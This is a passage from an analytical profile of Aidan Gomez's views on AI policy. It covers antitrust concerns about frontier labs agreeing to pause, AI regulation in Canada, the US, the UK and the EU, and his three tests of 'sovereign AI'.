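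An article in Lawfare proposes that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason". They would then weigh a deal's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as illegal whatever its benefits. This guidance would remove much of the fear without exempting anyone from the law.

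The second activity, agreeing to slow down, is much harder to defend. In the June 2026 article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In a comment to the US competition agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, suggests a useful test, which is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Sharing a test for bioweapons knowledge does none of these things, but an agreement between two labs to release better models later appears to restrict output.

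Gomez's argument is strongest on the part of Amodei's plan that most needs a waiver, because that part also most resembles a cartel. A law that set the pace would avoid this problem, since the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

Gomez's essay gives little space to the view that one can reject the waiver and still take the fear seriously. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he doesn't trust Amodei to fix the problem, partly because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse" but suggest how to structure safety talks without one.

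### The lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages.

Stan explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs take Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they had a legal problem, and the later statements as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

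These are still allegations, and working together for several weeks is not necessarily an agreement to slow down. In the complaint, the plaintiffs don't say that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that an agreement to slow down would be unlawful even if everyone involved was sincerely afraid, so they don't need Gomez's claim that fear is a pretext. They also have a different grievance from his, which is that they are paying for products that will improve more slowly. Gomez objects that his company and most of the world have no part in writing the rules.

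Such a cartel might not hold together. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does not want to join one, and that technology executives seem to compete by instinct. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, can raise prices only while enough producers limit their output. If Meta kept going at full speed, every lab that had slowed down would be under pressure to quit the deal. That should reassure Gomez a little, but it is bad news for anyone who hopes that the labs will slow down voluntarily.

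## What has he said about policy in Canada, the US, the UK and the EU?

By the time of the US dispute over the antitrust waiver, Gomez had been commenting on government policy for more than three years, starting with a Canadian bill.

### Canada

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have set duties for "high-impact" AI systems and banned uses that could cause serious harm. The government planned to define "high-impact" later, in regulations. Fines could have reached $25 million or 5% of a company's revenue.

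*Businesses warn Ottawa’s proposal for AI rules are too vague* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Gomez said in April 2023 he had "no idea" whether AIDA would apply to Cohere. A companion document from the government had not settled the question for him. He also feared that the fines would scare off investors and stifle a Canadian industry that had barely begun. The worry had some basis, since Cohere had raised only US$170 million by then.

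Others defended the vagueness. Philip Dawson, a former adviser at the ministry behind the bill, told Hemmadi that a skeletal law made sense for a technology changing so fast. The EU had put much more detail into its own draft and was already having to adapt it to generative AI. That month, according to The Logic, the heads of several startups and a group of prominent researchers urged Parliament to go ahead with AIDA, so Gomez did not speak for everyone in Canadian AI.

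On 17 April 2023, Gomez discussed AI law for half an hour on Law Bytes, the podcast of Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa (*Cohere AI CEO Aidan Gomez on the Emerging Legal and Regulatory Challenges*, 2023). Geist introduced the episode by raising the problems of bias, copyright, privacy and misinformation.

Cohere later proposed amendments to address the complaint about vagueness. In its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024), the company supported having a law but wanted a narrower one. It objected, for instance, that the bill would treat any AI system involved in any aspect of employment as high-impact, even if a person made the final decision. It wanted whoever deploys a model to assess the foreseeable harms, with the developer giving "appropriate support". It also cited research in which reducing bias in a model did not reliably reduce bias in the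 products built on it. This research is some of the best evidence Cohere has offered for regulating uses, but it is about bias, so we can learn little from it about cyberattacks.

In the brief, Cohere accepted some rules on models. It proposed limiting one section of the bill to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and requiring outside assessments only for systems that pose a significant risk. It said such assessments were expensive and that few experts could carry them out.

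AIDA failed along with Bill C-27 in January 2025, the law professor Teresa Scassa later told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). The present government has been less keen on regulation. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, warned that government may have "over-indexed" on it (Geist (2025)). In June 2026 the government published a national strategy that includes sovereign infrastructure, help for Canadian AI companies to grow, and a promise to be an anchor customer for them (DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026)). Cohere had asked for something similar in its 2023 statement to the US Senate forum.

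Gomez's recent remarks about Canada have mostly been about speed and ownership. In June 2026 he said that Canada and Europe "have to go much, much faster", and in September he gave the government members of his ALL IN panel three things to do, according to Kervin (2026) in *AI companies need to show their work*. He is also registered to lobby the federal government, including the Prime Minister's Office, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The Investigative Journalism Foundation found that Cohere had spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the US, Europe and the UK since 2023, and had received nearly $250 million from the Canadian government before the government's 2026 investment.

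Canada's policy now suits Cohere well as a seller, but it does less to provide the clear guidelines for particular uses that Gomez wanted in 2023. AIDA was vague, and ending it did not give hospitals or law firms that clarity either.

### United States

In September 2023 Cohere joined voluntary commitments that the White House had agreed with other AI companies that July. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release and to protect their models from theft, but no law enforced these promises.

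Gomez told Axios that governments were "early" this time because they were getting commitments before AI was widely used. He was pleased that officials were talking to people who had spent decades in research. He also described the US, the UK and Canada as closely coordinated and looking for consistent guidelines. He welcomed testing before release, a duty that applies to a model however it is used. This fits Cohere's later position of accepting testing and opposing licensing.

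By 2026 the coordination looked much weaker. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers. The government cited national security but gave no details, Riehl reported. Anthropic guessed that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The restriction was temporary, but it showed foreign customers that the US government could cut off their access without warning.

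In Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), Gomez called the US government's order forcing a model off the market "exactly the scenario that we have been warning against". He said the US was looking after its own interests "as it should", but that a country that had built critical infrastructure on an American service could lose that service. This is an oddly mild response from someone who distrusts rules on models, since such an order is about as heavy as model-level regulation gets. Gomez treated it as a supply problem, and he proposed the kind of product his company sells as the solution.

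He often describes the danger as a "single point of failure", the part of a system whose breakdown stops everything else. When the interviewer, Eric Newcomer, asked whether America was that point, Gomez said yes, and then described it as a small pool of large technology companies. Depending on one country and depending on a few companies are different risks. A bank that buys from three American labs instead of one has some protection if one raises its prices or goes out of business, but none if Washington restricts all three. The June order is good evidence for the risk of depending on one country, but it doesn't show much about the risk of depending on a few companies.

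In July, Cohere signed an open letter from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in support of open-weight models. The letter called for targeted legal and commercial measures against the "misappropriation" of American models, including by distillation (using one model to train another), instead of restrictions on open models. Cohere was the only signatory with headquarters in Canada, according to BetaKit. Frosst, not Gomez, explained the decision, writing that AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" if its users did not control it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta also signed, with Anthropic the major exception, so the letter did not clearly divide small companies from large ones.

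A month earlier, Gomez was less enthusiastic about open models. He told Newcomer that they look cheap but are "actually quite expensive to adopt", because someone has to run them and keep the surrounding software up to date. He compared them to open-source databases, which most companies pay someone else to manage. This view is compatible with releasing open models, since Cohere can give away a model and charge for the upkeep. But it also means that open weights alone won't give most customers the control that Frosst described.

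Gomez also gave less weight to distillation than the letter did. He was sure distillation had contributed to China's progress, but he called dismissing Chinese models as mere copies "cope".

### United Kingdom

The UK set out its approach in a white paper in March 2023. It rejected a broad law like the EU's and asked existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, as the law firm Freshfields explains. That July, Gomez told Axios that the UK's efforts impressed him most.

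He gave a clearer reason in February 2024, when the government responded to public comments on its white paper. He praised the government's "agile, principles-and-context based" approach, which he said could keep pace with the technology (UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). Cohere had recommended a similar approach to the US Senate forum four months earlier. The UK government also asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April and offered £10 million to help regulators build up their skills. The money began to address their shortage of expertise, though it was a small sum for a whole country.

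But the same document made a case for future binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, so the policy Gomez praised had room for rules on models. In its brief on AIDA a few weeks later, Cohere stressed that Britain would legislate only once it understood the risks better, and would apply any rules only to the most powerful systems.

Gomez had other reasons to be polite to the UK government. He is British and lives in London. The government launched its response at Cohere's London office, where the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, took a tour and held a question-and-answer session with him (Cohere (2024)). In June 2025 the company and the government signed a memorandum on public services, AI security and defence, which lists "informing the development of policy positions" as possible defence work (UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding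 between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025)). The memorandum is not binding and promises no contracts.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. When Cohere announced a larger London office in June 2026, he credited the UK with "forward-thinking regulatory frameworks" (Cohere (2026)). The binding rules were still not in place. In January, a British official had said that a single AI bill was probably unsuitable, and the government had postponed its consultation (Hersey (2026), *UK 'working with the community' on AI regulation, says govt official*). The King's Speech in May, which lists the government's planned laws, contained no further AI regulation. It included a bill to let businesses test new products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*).

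### European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and models, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Gomez has said little publicly about the Act, and most of what is known about Cohere's position comes from company statements.

In July 2025, Cohere announced that it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Cohere's *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025)). It had contributed to the drafting and asked for the code to be flexible enough to suit different technologies and sizes of company. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists both Cohere and Aleph Alpha as signatories. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced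 models.

Cohere could have refused to sign, as Meta did. Meta said that the code restricted innovation (Kroet (2025)). But signing doesn't prove that Cohere likes the Act, because the law applies either way and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that sells to European banks and ministries would probably want both.

In July 2026 Cohere also signed a code on marking AI-generated content, including the section for providers of AI systems (Cohere (2026)). This differs from its 2024 brief on AIDA, in which it argued that whoever deploys a model should have final responsibility for labelling, partly because a customer could remove the developer's watermark. The EU AI Act's marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, so Cohere was mostly agreeing to do what the law was about to require.

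In a July 2023 interview with Axios, Gomez said that knowing whether content came from a machine "should be a human right", and that nobody should be able to use a bot to impersonate a person. The EU has come closer than Britain to what he asked for. Its AI Act has an article on the subject, whereas Britain's sector-by-sector approach doesn't naturally produce a rule like this, which applies in every sector.

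The Act has also developed in an order that might frustrate Gomez, who wants clear rules on uses. In late 2025 the EU moved to pause its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, while the duties on general-purpose models were already in force. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, warned that companies' compliance work in the meantime could be wasted if the rules changed (Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025)).

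Gomez's best-known remark about Europe was about its dependence on foreign suppliers, not the AI Act. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris on 18 June 2026, he said that Europe risked "total technological irrelevance" if it didn't develop its own capabilities, according to eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). Without technology built at home, he said, a country's data, industries and defence would be "what others allow". He dismissed calls for a pause in AI development as "a very silly posture". He was also talking to customers, since Europe is Cohere's second-largest source of revenue.

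### Three tests of sovereignty

Cohere was already using the phrase "sovereign AI" in 2025, but the restriction on Anthropic gave Gomez an occasion to make it the centre of his politics. In his June 2026 article for Fortune, Gomez complained that many providers treat sovereignty as a marketing label. He proposed three tests of whether a country really has it:

1. **Control of the model.** The country can adapt the model to its own language and needs, and decides when to update it.
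2. **Control of the data.** The infrastructure is inside the country, and no outside company can reach the hardware or software. Storing data in a local data centre is not enough.
3. **Continued operation.** The country can move the same system to another cloud or to its own machines, and can keep it running if an outside provider shuts down its services.

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to summarise patient records. If it rents an American model that runs in a local data centre, the arrangement fails all three tests, because the provider controls updates, can reach the system from abroad and can turn it off. If the ministry installs a licensed Cohere model on its own servers, it does much better. It still needs Cohere for new versions and foreign companies for chips, but its copy will keep working.

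Suppose the ministry downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on the same servers. It can adapt the model, keep the data at home and ignore any order from Beijing, so it passes the tests about as well as Cohere's customer does. This is awkward for Gomez, who wants democracies to support one another's AI companies against China. His tests cover how much control the customer has, but not who built the model or what its builders may have trained into it, which he also seems to care about.

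Gomez does not think every country can build its own model. He told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that each country needs a "champion" to run its infrastructure, and that democracies should get the other layers from one another and "not spread our bets". Most countries would therefore still import their models, perhaps from Cohere. That can be an improvement on renting, because an installed copy is harder to take away, but calling it "sovereign" overstates the country's independence.

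Gomez told G7 leaders that more than one democracy should hold the top positions in AI, according to French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*. That goal is hard to reconcile with his comments to Newcomer that Cohere is "not trying to compete at the very frontier" and that the spending contest there is a losing race. In the same conversation, he asked for support for companies like Cohere so that China would face more than one democratic competitor. He may mean competition for customers rather than for the best model, which would make the two remarks consistent, but then backing Cohere wouldn't put a second democracy at the frontier.

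### Common standards and national control

On 17 June 2026 Gomez joined the G7 leaders and the heads of several AI companies for lunch in Evian, France. He said afterwards that they had agreed more than he expected, and that they thought democracies should deploy AI faster and work together on its dangers, such as cyber threats and risks to children. According to French Tech Journal, he insisted to a roomful of sceptical journalists that this agreement included the US. He also told Nolan that leaders and executives largely agreed that they needed to coordinate standards and regulation.

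This agreement was probably more limited than it sounds. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Gomez can support common standards and still dislike that proposal, and three months later he attacked Silicon Valley companies for trying to write the world's rules.

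Shared standards and national control are compatible in some ways. Countries could agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and each could run the test on its own servers. Brookings points to banking, where national regulators enforce capital rules agreed internationally. It wants AI standards to be enforceable, and it wants governments and civil society to help write them, which would address part of Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Small developers also gain from common rules, because they can comply once and sell in every country that shares them. Cohere made this argument against AIDA when it asked Canada to align its rules with those of its main trading partners.

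Canada had drafted a bill that covered more uses than the EU's, and Cohere wanted it narrowed to match. A government that must keep its rules close to other governments' has less freedom to act on its own values, and Gomez says that freedom is one of the things sovereignty protects.

The conflict is greater once a model is in use. Suppose researchers find that a widely used model can be tricked into helping someone attack a power grid. A company that runs the model on its own computers can fix it for every customer that day. If fifty governments have installed private copies, each has to decide whether to accept the fix, and under Gomez's first two tests nobody outside can install it for them or check that they have. A treaty could require quick updates and let foreign inspectors in, but each country would then give up full control over when its model changes and who can access the system.

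Gomez hasn't explained how he would handle such a case. It isn't a remote one, since cyber threats are one of the two dangers on which he says the G7 should coordinate. In June he was alarmed by the power to cut off a model from outside, but a safety regulator would sometimes want that power.
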